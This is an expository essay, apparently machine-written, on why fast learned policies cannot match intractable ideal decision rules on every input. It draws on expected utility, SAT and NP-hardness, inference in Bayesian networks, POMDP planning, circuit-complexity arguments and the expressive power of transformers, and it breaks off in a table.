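# Worst-Case Intractability and the Limits of Learned Approximations to Ideal Rationality

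## What does it mean for a trained system to approximate an ideal decision rule?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Under the orthodox ideal rule, the agent uses Bayes' theorem to update its beliefs on new evidence, then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Following this rule takes a great deal of computation on all but small problems, so engineers often train a neural network instead, using examples or rounds of practice, to map a situation straight to an action. How well the network can substitute for the ideal calculation is partly a question for computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

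### The ideal rule on a small example

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the walker distinguishes three kinds of weather and has one piece of evidence, a barometer that fell overnight.

| | Dry | Drizzle | Downpour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the evidence | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
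| Chance of a falling barometer in that weather | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Product of the two rows above | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Probability after the evidence | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Utility of leaving it | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Before the walker looks at the barometer, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, against 5 for taking it. Bayes' theorem then multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the evidence in that weather and divides by the total of the products, which is 0.30. With the new probabilities, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 4, and the walker should take it. In symbols, with *s* for a state of the world, *e* for the evidence, *a* for an action and Σ for a sum over all the states:

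P(s | e) = P(e | s) P(s) / Σ P(e | s′) P(s′)

EU(a) = Σ P(s | e) U(a, s)

The ideal rule picks an action with the largest EU(a). Using the formula means assuming that the weather does not depend on what the walker does. When states and acts are not independent, decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use in the sum.

The best choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's version of the example, the chance of rain is 60%, and the utilities are 10 for being dry and unburdened, 5 for being dry with an umbrella, and 0 for being wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are changed to 8, 4 and 2, the ranking stays the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. A system that has learned only how the outcomes rank will therefore sometimes choose wrongly.

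The theory does not require an agent to do these sums. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, and on that view a rational agent need only act *as if* it maximised expected utility. A trained system can therefore approximate the ideal rule by producing similar outputs, however it computes them. We can count how often the system picks the same action as the rule, or add up the expected utility it loses when it picks a different one. For example, a walker who leaves the umbrella behind after the barometer has fallen loses 5 − 4 = 1 unit of expected utility.

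The table has three columns because the example has three states. If the outcome depended on twenty separate yes-or-no facts, the table would need 2²⁰ columns, a little over a million, and each additional fact would double the number of columns.

### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and SAT

Complexity theorists judge a method by how its running time grows with the length *n* of the input, where running time is the largest number of basic steps the method takes on any input of that length. A method runs in polynomial time if this number grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as n² or n³. Polynomial-time methods are conventionally considered feasible, and methods whose running time grows exponentially, such as 2ⁿ, infeasible. At a billion steps per second, a method that takes n³ steps processes an input of length 60 in about 0.2 milliseconds, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than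 36 years. At length 100, the times are one millisecond and about forty trillion years.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, however long it takes to find them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares such problems to jigsaw puzzles. Anyone can see whether a finished puzzle is right. Finding the arrangement is easy if the pieces have an obvious pattern, but may take a painstaking search if the pattern is missing or misleading.

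The standard example is SAT: given a logical formula, does some assignment of true and false to its variables make the whole formula true? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* has a small one, which in everyday notation reads

(p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (p or not q or not r).

Three variables have 2³ = 8 possible assignments. Each bracket, or clause, is false only when all three of its parts are false, so each clause rules out exactly one of the eight.

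| Clause | The one assignment that makes it false |
|---|---|
| p or q or r | p false, q false, r false |
| not p or q or not r | p true, q false, r true |
| p or not q or not r | p false, q true, r true |

Five assignments remain, so the formula is satisfiable. A quicker way to show this is to set r to false, which makes both clauses containing "not r" true whatever p and q are, and to set p to true, which satisfies the remaining clause. Modern SAT programs rely on shortcuts of this kind, but no known method guarantees that they will always be available. In bad cases the work grows exponentially with the number of variables, even though checking any proposed assignment takes a single pass through the formula.

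Stephen Cook (1971) and Leonid Levin (1973) independently proved that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation into SAT. The translation turns each input into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer to the original question is yes, so a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A problem to which every problem in NP translates in this way is NP-hard, and one that is also in NP, as SAT is, is NP-complete. Because translations can be chained, researchers can prove that a new problem is NP-hard by translating SAT, or any other problem known to be NP-hard, into it in polynomial time. Richard Karp published a list of 21 NP-complete problems in 1972, and researchers have been adding to it ever since.

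The claim that no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time is equivalent to the conjecture P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has proved this conjecture, but most researchers believe it, largely because decades of work on many NP-complete problems have produced no fast method for any of them. On 23 November 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic separately published claimed proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns the computation of polynomials by arithmetic operations. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof had passed three independently built proof-checking programs, but there was no public record yet of a full review by human mathematicians. Even a correct proof of VP ≠ VNP would not establish P ≠ NP, so every result that assumes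 P ≠ NP remains conditional.

### Worst case and average case

Complexity theorists define running time by the worst case, so a single slow input of length *n* makes a method slow at that length. Similarly, the worst-case standard for correctness counts a method as successful only if it succeeds on every input. An average-case standard measures success on inputs drawn from a fixed probability distribution.

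A program can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Suppose a program outputs "satisfiable" for every formula without reading it, and every formula it is given has at most seven different clauses. Each clause is built like the ones in the example, with p, q and r each appearing once, with or without a "not". Each such clause rules out one of the eight possible assignments, so seven clauses always leave at least one, and the program is right every time. But the formula that contains all eight possible clauses rules out every assignment, and the program still outputs "satisfiable". No amount of testing on the shorter formulas would have distinguished this program from a correct one.

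For a trained system, the distribution of most interest is the training distribution, from which its training inputs came. A distribution shift is a difference between those inputs and the ones the system receives in use, which in the example is one extra clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* record a common observation that worst-case complexity is often the more reliable guide to a problem's difficulty unless one can make fairly specific assumptions about the likely inputs. Anyone who deploys a trained system makes such an assumption, usually without writing it down.

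### Explicit search and learned policies

There are two basic ways of producing a decision, and both start from the problem of finding the best action in a situation *x*. The loss from taking a candidate action *y* in *x* is f(y; x), which for the ideal rule is negative expected utility. The best action, y*(x), is the *y* that minimizes f(y; x).

Explicit search computes an answer for each input by generating candidates and comparing their values of *f*. For example, a chess program can build a tree of possible moves from the current position, then build another when the position changes. With more computing time, the search can consider more candidates.

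A learned policy is a trained function from inputs to actions or answers that uses a bounded amount of computation per input. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes two common ways to train one. Training can adjust the function's parameters to minimise the average value of the objective *f* for its answers, or to bring those answers as close as possible, on average, to solutions already found by a slower method. Both methods average over a distribution of inputs, so they train the policy for average-case performance. Amos calls a model fully amortised if it has no access to *f* when it produces an answer. Such a model can be very fast, but it cannot check whether another answer would be better.

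A trained network can be much faster than solving each problem from scratch. Amos timed a network that had learned to solve a kind of optimisation problem that arises in fitting a statistical model to images of handwritten digits. The network took 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving the batch from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. If training had taken an hour, the network would have saved that much time after about 450 batches. Amos adds that fully amortised models tend to work best when the solutions are predictable from the inputs, the space of possible answers is fairly small and the range of inputs is not too wide.

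Since 2022, writers on AI safety have used the terms *direct* and *amortised optimisation* for this contrast, partly because they expect the two to fail in different ways. The distinction is older. *Control as Hybrid Inference* (2020) applies it to choosing actions, using "iterative" instead of "direct". An iterative method optimises afresh for each data point, while an amortised one optimises a single function over a whole dataset. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) maps the distinction, with some reservations, onto a division in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. Iterative inference corresponds to model-based methods, which plan with a model of their surroundings, and amortised inference corresponds to model-free methods, which learn a response directly. The same work reports that amortised estimates are generally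 worse than iterative ones.

"Amortised" is an accounting term for spreading out a cost, and it came into this field from research on probabilistic inference. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) used "amortized inference" to mean doing computation in advance so that a wide range of later queries can be answered quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014) applied the idea to human psychology in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*. They pointed out that standard inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones, and they doubted that people work this way.

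To test this, they showed 146 people a chain of command in which an enemy was trying to bribe the officers. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected and 0.3 if not, and participants judged whether a given officer would defect, given what some of the others had done. One question was a component of a harder one. When the simpler question came first, a participant's answer to it helped to predict their answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). When it came second, there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, which measured speed, people sped up more on the harder question if they had already seen its component. The correlation is modest, and reusing a stored partial result is simpler than producing answers for new inputs, as a trained network does. But in both cases, earlier computation reduces the computation needed for later answers.

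### Systems that do both

Few strong systems are purely one or the other. AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind built, used neural networks to propose moves and to estimate who was winning, and a tree search to decide which lines of play to explore with their help. Amos's name for a model that consults the objective while producing its answer is *semi-amortised*. In a simple version the system learns a starting guess y⁰ and then improves it by *K* steps of gradient descent, each a small move in the direction that lowers the cost fastest:

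yᵗ = yᵗ⁻¹ − α ∇f(yᵗ⁻¹; x), for t = 1, …, K,

where α sets the size of the step. With K = 0 only the learned guess is left. The larger *K* is, the more of the work happens on the input at hand.

A language model, a network trained to continue text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, also falls between the two. Each token takes a bounded amount of computation, so a model that has to reply immediately, in a few tokens, is a learned policy. If it writes out intermediate steps first, each token becomes part of the input for the next. The total computation can then grow with the difficulty of the question, and the model can try a candidate answer, check it and discard it. This is much like explicit search, except that the model has learned how to propose answers, check them and decide when to stop. Developers can also run the search outside the model, by sampling many answers and keeping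 the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. Or they can train the model against the same scores until its first answer tends to be good, which moves computation from use into training.

Researchers disagree about whether a network might already carry out something like a search while computing a single token. The answer doesn't affect the definition of a learned policy, which bounds the total computation per input, including any internal search.

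The central claim is that if P ≠ NP, no learned policy that runs in polynomial time can match the ideal rule on every input, because choosing as the rule would is NP-hard in general. Where a policy does match the rule, its success depends on structure, meaning regularities in the inputs that make an otherwise intractable problem quick to solve. We should therefore expect the policy to fail mainly on inputs that lack the structure its training relied on, including some that look ordinary. A system that can recognise such inputs may fall back on explicit search, but this recovers only part of what the policy loses, because search is also intractable in the worst case.

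## How hard is it to compute what an ideally rational agent would do?

The umbrella table had one column for each state of the world, and twenty yes-or-no facts would have needed more than a million columns. We can usually write down the same probabilities in a much shorter form, so the difficulty is in computing answers from that shorter description.

### Updating beliefs

A Bayesian network is a short description of this kind. It lists the variables and gives each one a table of probabilities, with an entry for every combination of values of the few variables that directly influence it. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state. If at most three variables directly influence each variable, twenty yes-or-no variables need at most 20 × 2³ = 160 numbers. Inference in the network means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others,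 which is the belief half of the ideal rule.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. It is hard because a network can encode a logical formula. Each of the formula's *n* variables becomes a fair coin, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a node whose probability table is the operator's truth table. The last node is true exactly when the whole formula is true. If *k* of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfy the formula, that node has probability k/2ⁿ of being true. For the three-clause formula of the previous section the probability is 5/8, and for the formula with all eight clauses it is 0. A program that computes this probability exactly also determines whether *k* is zero, so it solves SAT. It also counts the satisfying assignments, which complexity theorists believe is even harder.

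Few agents need an exact answer. An agent that can tolerate an error of 0.01 can toss the *n* coins, check whether the formula comes out true, and repeat. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,500 repetitions put the observed frequency within 0.01 of k/2ⁿ with at least 95% probability, however large *n* is. The same method estimates the expected utility of any single action, provided that the agent can simulate the action's results and the utilities lie in a fixed range. If there are only a few actions, the agent can sample each one and pick the one with the highest estimated utility.

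Even without evidence, matching the ideal choice exactly is hard. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) constructs a proposition whose probability is above one half if a set of constraints has a solution and just below one half if it has none. Deciding whether the proposition is more likely true than false therefore requires determining whether the constraints have a solution. But if solutions are so rare that sampling misses them, the probability is almost exactly one half, and a wrong answer loses almost no expected utility. So without evidence, an agent with few actions can easily do almost as well as the ideal rule.

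### A bet that decides SAT

Evidence changes this, as a simplified version of the standard hardness proofs shows. Take any formula with *n* variables. An agent believes the variables are fair coins, and that a separate proposition *w*, independent of the coins, is true with probability 2⁻²ⁿ. It then learns *E*, the statement "*w* is true, or the coins satisfy the formula". It can now accept a bet, gaining 1 if *w* is true and losing 1 if *w* is false, or decline and get 0.

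The network for this problem needs only two more nodes than the network for the formula, and the number 2⁻²ⁿ takes about 2n binary digits to write down. The agent's problem is therefore not much longer than the formula itself. *E* is certain if *w* is true and has probability k/2ⁿ if *w* is false, so Bayes' theorem gives

P(w | E) = 2⁻²ⁿ / (2⁻²ⁿ + (1 − 2⁻²ⁿ) k/2ⁿ).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, *k* is 0 and the posterior probability of *w* is 1, since nothing else could have made *E* true. If the formula is satisfiable, *k* is at least 1. The posterior is then largest when *k* = 1, where it equals 1 / (2ⁿ + 1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which is less than 2⁻ⁿ. The expected utility of accepting the bet is 2P(*w* | *E*) − 1. The values for three variables are as follows.

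| Formula | Satisfying assignments | P(E) | P(w given E) | Expected utility of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three clauses of the earlier example | 5 | 0.63 | 0.02 | −0.95 |
| Seven of the eight possible clauses | 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 | −0.77 |
| All eight clauses | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | +1 |

The agent should accept exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If it could choose correctly on every such bet in polynomial time, it could also solve SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

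Approximating the posterior is no easier. The posteriors in the two cases differ by almost 1, so any estimate with an error smaller than (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)/2, which is just under one half, is enough to tell which case holds. An agent that always answers "one half" without looking at the problem has an error of at most one half, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably smaller error on every input. Measuring the error in relative terms doesn't make the problem easier either. With twenty variables, an estimate within a factor of 1,000 of the true posterior is still accurate enough to decide SAT.

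Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard. Their 1997 paper, *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, states the result in its broad form, that approximating a conditional probability "in any sense" is NP-hard even when the agent has observed only one variable. The result applies to networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, and the bet relies on such probabilities in both the prior for *w* and the truth tables.

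Sampling fails on the bet. The obvious method is to simulate the coins and *w* together, discard every run in which *E* is false, and count how often *w* is true in the rest. Suppose there are fifty variables and the computer does a billion runs per second. If a single assignment satisfies the formula, the agent waits about thirteen days, on average, for the first run it can keep. If no assignment does, the average wait is forty trillion years. After an hour the agent will almost certainly have kept no runs in either case, so it can't tell which case it is in. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) describes the same problem for simulation methods in general. The number of trials needed is finite only if the probability being estimated is above zero, and finding out whether it is above zero is itself NP-hard.

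Drawing samples from the posterior distribution instead of computing probabilities does not avoid the difficulty of the bet. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, an explainer from a research group, notes that under reasonable assumptions there are distributions that a program can sample efficiently but whose probabilities it cannot compute efficiently. In the bet, however, sampling is hard too. A single draw of *w* from its posterior is true for certain if the formula is unsatisfiable, and false with probability above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ if it is satisfiable, so one draw would almost certainly give the right answer to SAT.

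An agent that declines every bet of this kind is wrong only when the formula is unsatisfiable. In that case *E* had a probability of just 2⁻²ⁿ, so before the evidence arrives, always declining has an expected loss of at most 2⁻²ⁿ. The hardness of updating beliefs therefore shows that an agent can end up in situations where it can't work out what to do, but not that it should expect to lose much overall. Showing that requires the results on planning.

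### Planning when the state is hidden

In most real decisions an agent acts more than once and learns something between actions. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in a state that the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state, takes an action and collects a reward. The state then changes with probabilities that depend on the action. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) mentions the example of deciding when to feed a baby, where hunger is the hidden state and the parent has to guess it from the baby's mood and the time since the last feed. The planning problem is to find a rule for choosing actions that has the highest expected total reward, given all the probabilities.

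If the parent could see the hunger directly, planning would be easy. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and takes on the order of K⁴ operations when the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most K. When the state is hidden, the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are 4²⁰ possible histories after twenty steps, or about a trillion. The agent can replace the history with its current belief, the posterior distribution over states. But it then has to plan for a range of possible beliefs, and the number of points needed to cover that range finely enough grows exponentially with the number of states.

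Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the optimal plan is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, so if P ≠ NP, no PSPACE-hard problem has a polynomial-time solution. Planning is this hard because it resembles a game against chance. In one such game, the agent and a coin take turns setting the variables of a formula, and the agent wins if the formula ends up true. To find its best first move, the agent has to work out its best reply to each result of the first toss, then to each result of the next, and so on to the end. A complete plan for this game therefore has an entry for every sequence of tosses, whereas a solution to SAT is a single assignment that anyone can check quickly.

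Finding a good plan is still hard, even if it doesn't have to be the best one. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011; first published in 2001) shows this with a world in which the agent observes nothing. Take a formula with *m* clauses, one of which is chosen at random and hidden from the agent. The agent sets the variables one after another and passes the test if its assignment makes the hidden clause true. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can pass every time. If it is unsatisfiable, every assignment leaves at least one clause false, so the agent passes with probability at most 1 − 1/*m*. Because this bound is close to 1 for a long formula, the test is repeated *m*² times with a new random clause each time, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it passes every test.

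If a formula with ten clauses is unsatisfiable, the agent's probability of success is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, which is less than 0.00003. If the formula is satisfiable, the best plan is worth 1. The value of a fixed sequence of actions is easy to compute, so a fast method that always found a plan worth at least 1% of the best one would decide SAT.

The objection to the bet doesn't apply here, because the agent loses nearly everything it could have expected at the start. The agent also has no evidence to condition on. Sampling can still estimate the value of any one plan, as it did for a single action, but the agent has 2ⁿ assignments to choose from for each test and can't sample them all.

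Lusena and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that do get observations and can use their whole history. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the value of the best plan to within any fixed relative error below 100% unless P = PSPACE. They also consider agents with no memory, which always react the same way to the same observation. For these agents, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a rule that does even as well as the average one unless P = NP.

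These results concern relative error, which is measured as a fraction of the best achievable reward. Additive error is an absolute amount. When rewards have no upper limit, the two are closely linked, because multiplying all the rewards by a large number makes any fixed amount of error negligible. Rewards that must lie between 0 and 1 can't be scaled up this way. In that case, according to *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022), the 1987 proof rules out only approximations with exponentially small error, and later papers, including the one by Lusena and colleagues, showed that approximation to within a constant error is also hard.

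Golowich and colleagues noticed that the agent is completely blind in the simpler of the 1987 constructions, as it is in the repeated test, and asked whether informative observations would make planning easy. They studied worlds in which each observation reveals the full state with some fixed probability and is otherwise random noise, and the agent cannot tell which it has received. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the value of the best plan to within 0.1 in these worlds, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the conjecture, stronger than P ≠ NP, that solving SAT with three-part clauses takes time exponential in the number of variables. The time required for planning in these worlds, however, grows only a little faster than a polynomial.

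They also prove that, unless another widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, there are POMDPs for which no near-optimal plan has a description that is short enough to store and lets a polynomial-time program read off the next action. A trained network is one such description, so on these problems no amount of training could fit a near-optimal plan into a network of practical size.

One of the planning results does not depend on an unproved conjecture. Lusena and colleagues show that when a compact network of variables describes the states of the world, planning to within a constant additive error is EXP-hard, even if the agent sees the state perfectly. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and theorists have proved that it is larger than P, the class solvable in polynomial time. For some problems with a hidden state and no final step, approximate planning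 is not computable.

None of this implies that fast planners do badly on typical problems. Lusena and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal on many instances. They conclude that nobody can guarantee this for every instance, and that testing on examples may therefore be the most appropriate way to judge a planner. Developers of learned policies also have to judge a policy by its results on the problems they happen to test.

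### Can approximation cure intractability?

Cognitive scientists have argued over what these results mean for the human mind. Some of them model vision, language learning and much else as Bayesian inference. These modellers generally accept that exact inference is intractable, but some, including Chater, Tenenbaum and Yuille (2006) and Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, have held that inexact algorithms can approximate it efficiently. If they are right, intractability would be no objection to their models.

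In a letter to a journal editor, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij reply that this claim is mathematically unfounded. They agree that brains probably use quick and inexact methods, but they deny that being inexact is enough to make a computation feasible.

Many cognitive models include a search for the most probable explanation. Given some observations, the task is to find the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses, as a doctor might look for the most likely combination of diseases behind a set of symptoms. Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that this is intractable even when the size of the belief network grows only in proportion to the number of variables. Abdelbar and Hedetniemi (1998) showed that finding an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum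 is also NP-hard. For any threshold between 0 and 1, finding an explanation at least that probable is NP-hard too.

Modellers can answer that they run approximate algorithms all the time, and that the algorithms are fast and give good results. Kwisthout and colleagues accept this, but explain it by saying that the model is more general than the inputs the program has been run on. The model covers every possible network and every set of observations. The program has only been run on some of them, and it does well on inputs for which exact or approximate computation was already tractable. In their view, the modeller should say which inputs those are and prove that restricting the model to them makes the problem tractable. Tractability then comes from the restriction rather than from approximation, and the computation on the restricted inputs can even be exact.

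Part of the dispute is about what "approximate" means. An explanation can be nearly as probable as the best one without resembling it at all, and sampling methods usually guarantee neither closeness in probability nor resemblance, only a good chance of success. Kwisthout later distinguished four meanings of the word and found that approximation is intractable in general under all of them.

| What the method guarantees | A polynomial-time method for every input would imply |
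|---|---|
| An explanation whose probability is within a fixed factor of the highest | P = NP |
| An explanation that agrees with the best one on at least one variable | P = NP |
| One of the *m* most probable explanations, for a fixed *m* | P = NP |
| The best explanation, with a probability of success clearly above one half | Randomised programs can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time |

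The last row matters most for sampling, and Kwisthout's result there partly supports the modellers. For a restricted version of the problem, a randomised method can succeed on some networks that are too densely connected for exact inference, as long as the best explanation is probable enough. Approximation can therefore let an agent handle more inputs, but still not all of them, so the letter's main point stands.

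All of these theorems are about the worst case, so they do not contradict a modeller who claims only that people reason well about the situations they actually meet. But this claim is weaker than the original one, and it is incomplete until the modeller says what those situations have in common, such as a limit on how densely the variables are connected.

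## Why can no fast learned policy match an intractable rule on every input?

A program that chose correctly on every bet in the previous section could also decide SAT. But a learned policy has an advantage over an ordinary program. Training may have used months of computing time before the policy received its first input, and the policy's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) store the results. The argument against fast learned policies has to account for this earlier computation.

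1. Choosing as the ideal rule would is NP-hard.
2. A trained network whose size and running time are polynomial in the length of the input is equivalent to a logical circuit of polynomial size, however much its training cost.
3. No family of polynomial-size circuits solves SAT.

So if developers train a polynomial-size network for each input length, the networks for infinitely many of those lengths will each choose wrongly on at least one input.

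### Hard inputs in a fixed world

In the bet, the formula was part of the agent's model of the world, so each new formula required a new model. A trained system usually deals with one world, and only its observations change. Training might then solve the hard part of the problem once, in advance.

A small change to the bet shows that this hope fails in general. Every possible three-part clause on *n* variables gets its own switch, which is on or off with equal probability. With 50 variables there are 156,800 switches. The evidence *E* means "*w* is true, or the coins satisfy every clause whose switch is on". The agent sees all the switches, learns *E*, and accepts or declines the bet on *w* as before. Its prior beliefs are the same for every bet of a given size, so training can take advantage of them for as long as the developers like. But the switches can represent any formula, and the agent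 should still accept exactly when that formula is unsatisfiable.

The premise fails for a policy whose inputs can't express such formulas. For example, the argument doesn't apply to a policy that only decides about umbrellas, based on three kinds of weather and one barometer.

### Weights as advice

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of "and", "or" and "not" gates that takes *n* bits and outputs an answer. Inputs of a different length need a different circuit. A problem is in the class P/poly if it has a circuit for every input length and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Equivalently, a problem is in P/poly if a polynomial-time program can solve it when given a polynomial-length string of *advice* along with the input. The advice must be the same for all inputs of the same length.

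Weights are advice in this sense because they are the same for every input, and the definition doesn't limit how much computation goes into producing them. Advice can even contain answers that no program could compute, such as one bit for each *n* that records whether the *n*th computer program ever halts. P/poly therefore allows more than any real training run does.

Replacing each addition and multiplication of limited-precision numbers with a small block of gates turns a network into a circuit. More generally, any program that takes T(n) steps has an equivalent circuit with about T(n) log T(n) gates. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this standard result to place P inside P/poly. The argument holds for any network architecture whose total computation is polynomial.

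Random choices don't help either. Suppose a policy tosses coins and answers each yes-or-no question correctly with probability two thirds. Repeating the policy enough times and taking the majority answer brings the chance of an error on any one input of length *n* below 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, so a random sequence of tosses produces fewer than one error across all of them on average. At least one sequence must produce no errors, and the advice can include that sequence.

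### The evidence that small circuits for SAT do not exist

If a polynomial-time program could construct small circuits for SAT, it could then run them, and P would equal NP. So assuming P ≠ NP is enough when training takes polynomial time and uses no randomness, or when a single network with fixed weights handles inputs of every length. The third premise is stronger because it also rules out the existence of good weights that nobody could find in a reasonable time. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports a similar speculation by Gil Kalai that an efficient program for conversing like a person might exist even though finding it would take exponential resources.

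Nobody has proved the third premise. The main evidence for it is a 1980 theorem by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton about the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes of questions that starts with NP. A question in NP has the form "is there a *y* such that...", followed by a condition that is quick to check. Questions at the second level have two alternating parts, such as "is there a first move that works against every reply?", and each further level adds another alternation. Most theorists believe that every level contains questions that the levels below do not. Karp and Lipton showed that if SAT had polynomial-size circuits, the whole hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

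The proof starts from a question like "does every move *x* have a winning reply *y*?", where a winning reply is quick to recognise. For a given *x*, finding the reply is a SAT problem. A circuit that decides SAT can also find solutions by setting the first variable to true, checking whether the rest is still satisfiable, changing the variable to false if it isn't, and going on to the next variable. If small circuits for SAT exist, the original question therefore has the same answer as "is there a circuit that finds a winning reply to every *x*?". A faulty circuit can't produce a false "yes", because its replies are quick to check. This swaps the order from "for every... there is" to "there is... for every", and repeating the swap brings every higher level down to the second.

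In a trained system, a single set of weights would replace a separate search for each *x*. Theorists consider such a collapse unlikely, but Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, point out that it would be much less dramatic than P = NP. The argument about trained networks therefore needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and the evidence for that assumption is somewhat weaker.

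### Why the errors cannot be few

The three premises imply that a fast learned policy makes errors at infinitely many input lengths. If it made only finitely many errors, a programmer could correct it by storing the right answers to those inputs. Chen, Jin and Williams (2024) note this about algorithms in general in *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences*.

The errors also cannot be confined to a few isolated lengths. Repeating clauses or adding other padding can extend a short formula to any greater length, so a network that is right on all inputs of length *n*² also gives the right answers for length *n*. If, for every large *n*, some network were fully correct at a length between *n* and *n*², padding would give correct answers at every length, which the rule's intractability rules out. So for infinitely many *n*, the networks err at every length from *n* to *n*².

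We can also use stored answers to show that the policy must make many errors. Suppose it makes at most n³ errors on inputs of each length n. A list of those inputs with their correct answers takes about n⁴ bits, which is 12.5 megabytes at n = 100. The policy and the list together still have polynomial size and are right on every input, which contradicts the third premise. Compiling the list might take longer than the age of the universe, but the time spent producing advice doesn't count toward its size. So for any fixed power of n, the number of errors exceeds it at infinitely many lengths.

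This version of the argument uses a new list for each input length. A single program that handles every length would need an infinite list, so showing that its errors can't be few takes a harder proof. Mitsunori Ogihara and Osamu Watanabe proved the key theorem in 1991. Hemaspaandra and Williams explain what that theorem and later results imply for a deterministic polynomial-time program that tries to solve an NP-hard problem.

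| Suppose the number of errors at length *n* is at most | Then |
|---|---|
| A fixed power of *n* | P = NP |
| *n* raised to a fixed power of log *n* | Every problem in NP has an algorithm that takes time *n* raised to a power of log *n* |
| 2^(nᶜ), for every *c* > 0, once *n* is large enough | The polynomial hierarchy collapses |

Hemaspaandra and Williams add that the same limits apply to a program that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes says "don't know". A system that refers difficult cases to a slower method must therefore refer more than polynomially many of them at some input lengths, even if it recognises every difficult case.

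### What a transformer can compute

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every position in the text a weighted average of information from other positions. The model processes all positions in parallel, so the longest chain of dependent operations in a single pass doesn't grow with the input's length.

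This puts a single pass in TC⁰, well below P. TC⁰ contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth can solve when they may also use "majority" gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that each layer is equivalent to a small block of circuitry of fixed depth, and that the number of layers is also fixed. The circuit needs majority gates because it has to average *n* numbers, each with a number of bits proportional to log *n*.

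Many problems with fast ordinary algorithms appear to lie outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. A single pass can't solve this problem at every size unless some widely believed conjectures are false. *Let Me Think!* (2025), which compares long and short reasoning, supports the same conclusion for the smooth "softmax" attention that real models use. It uses a theorem by David Chiang to show that TC⁰ functions can approximate the output of such a model with exponentially small error.

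A model can solve more problems if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how this gain depends on the number of steps.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What the model can decide |
|---|---|
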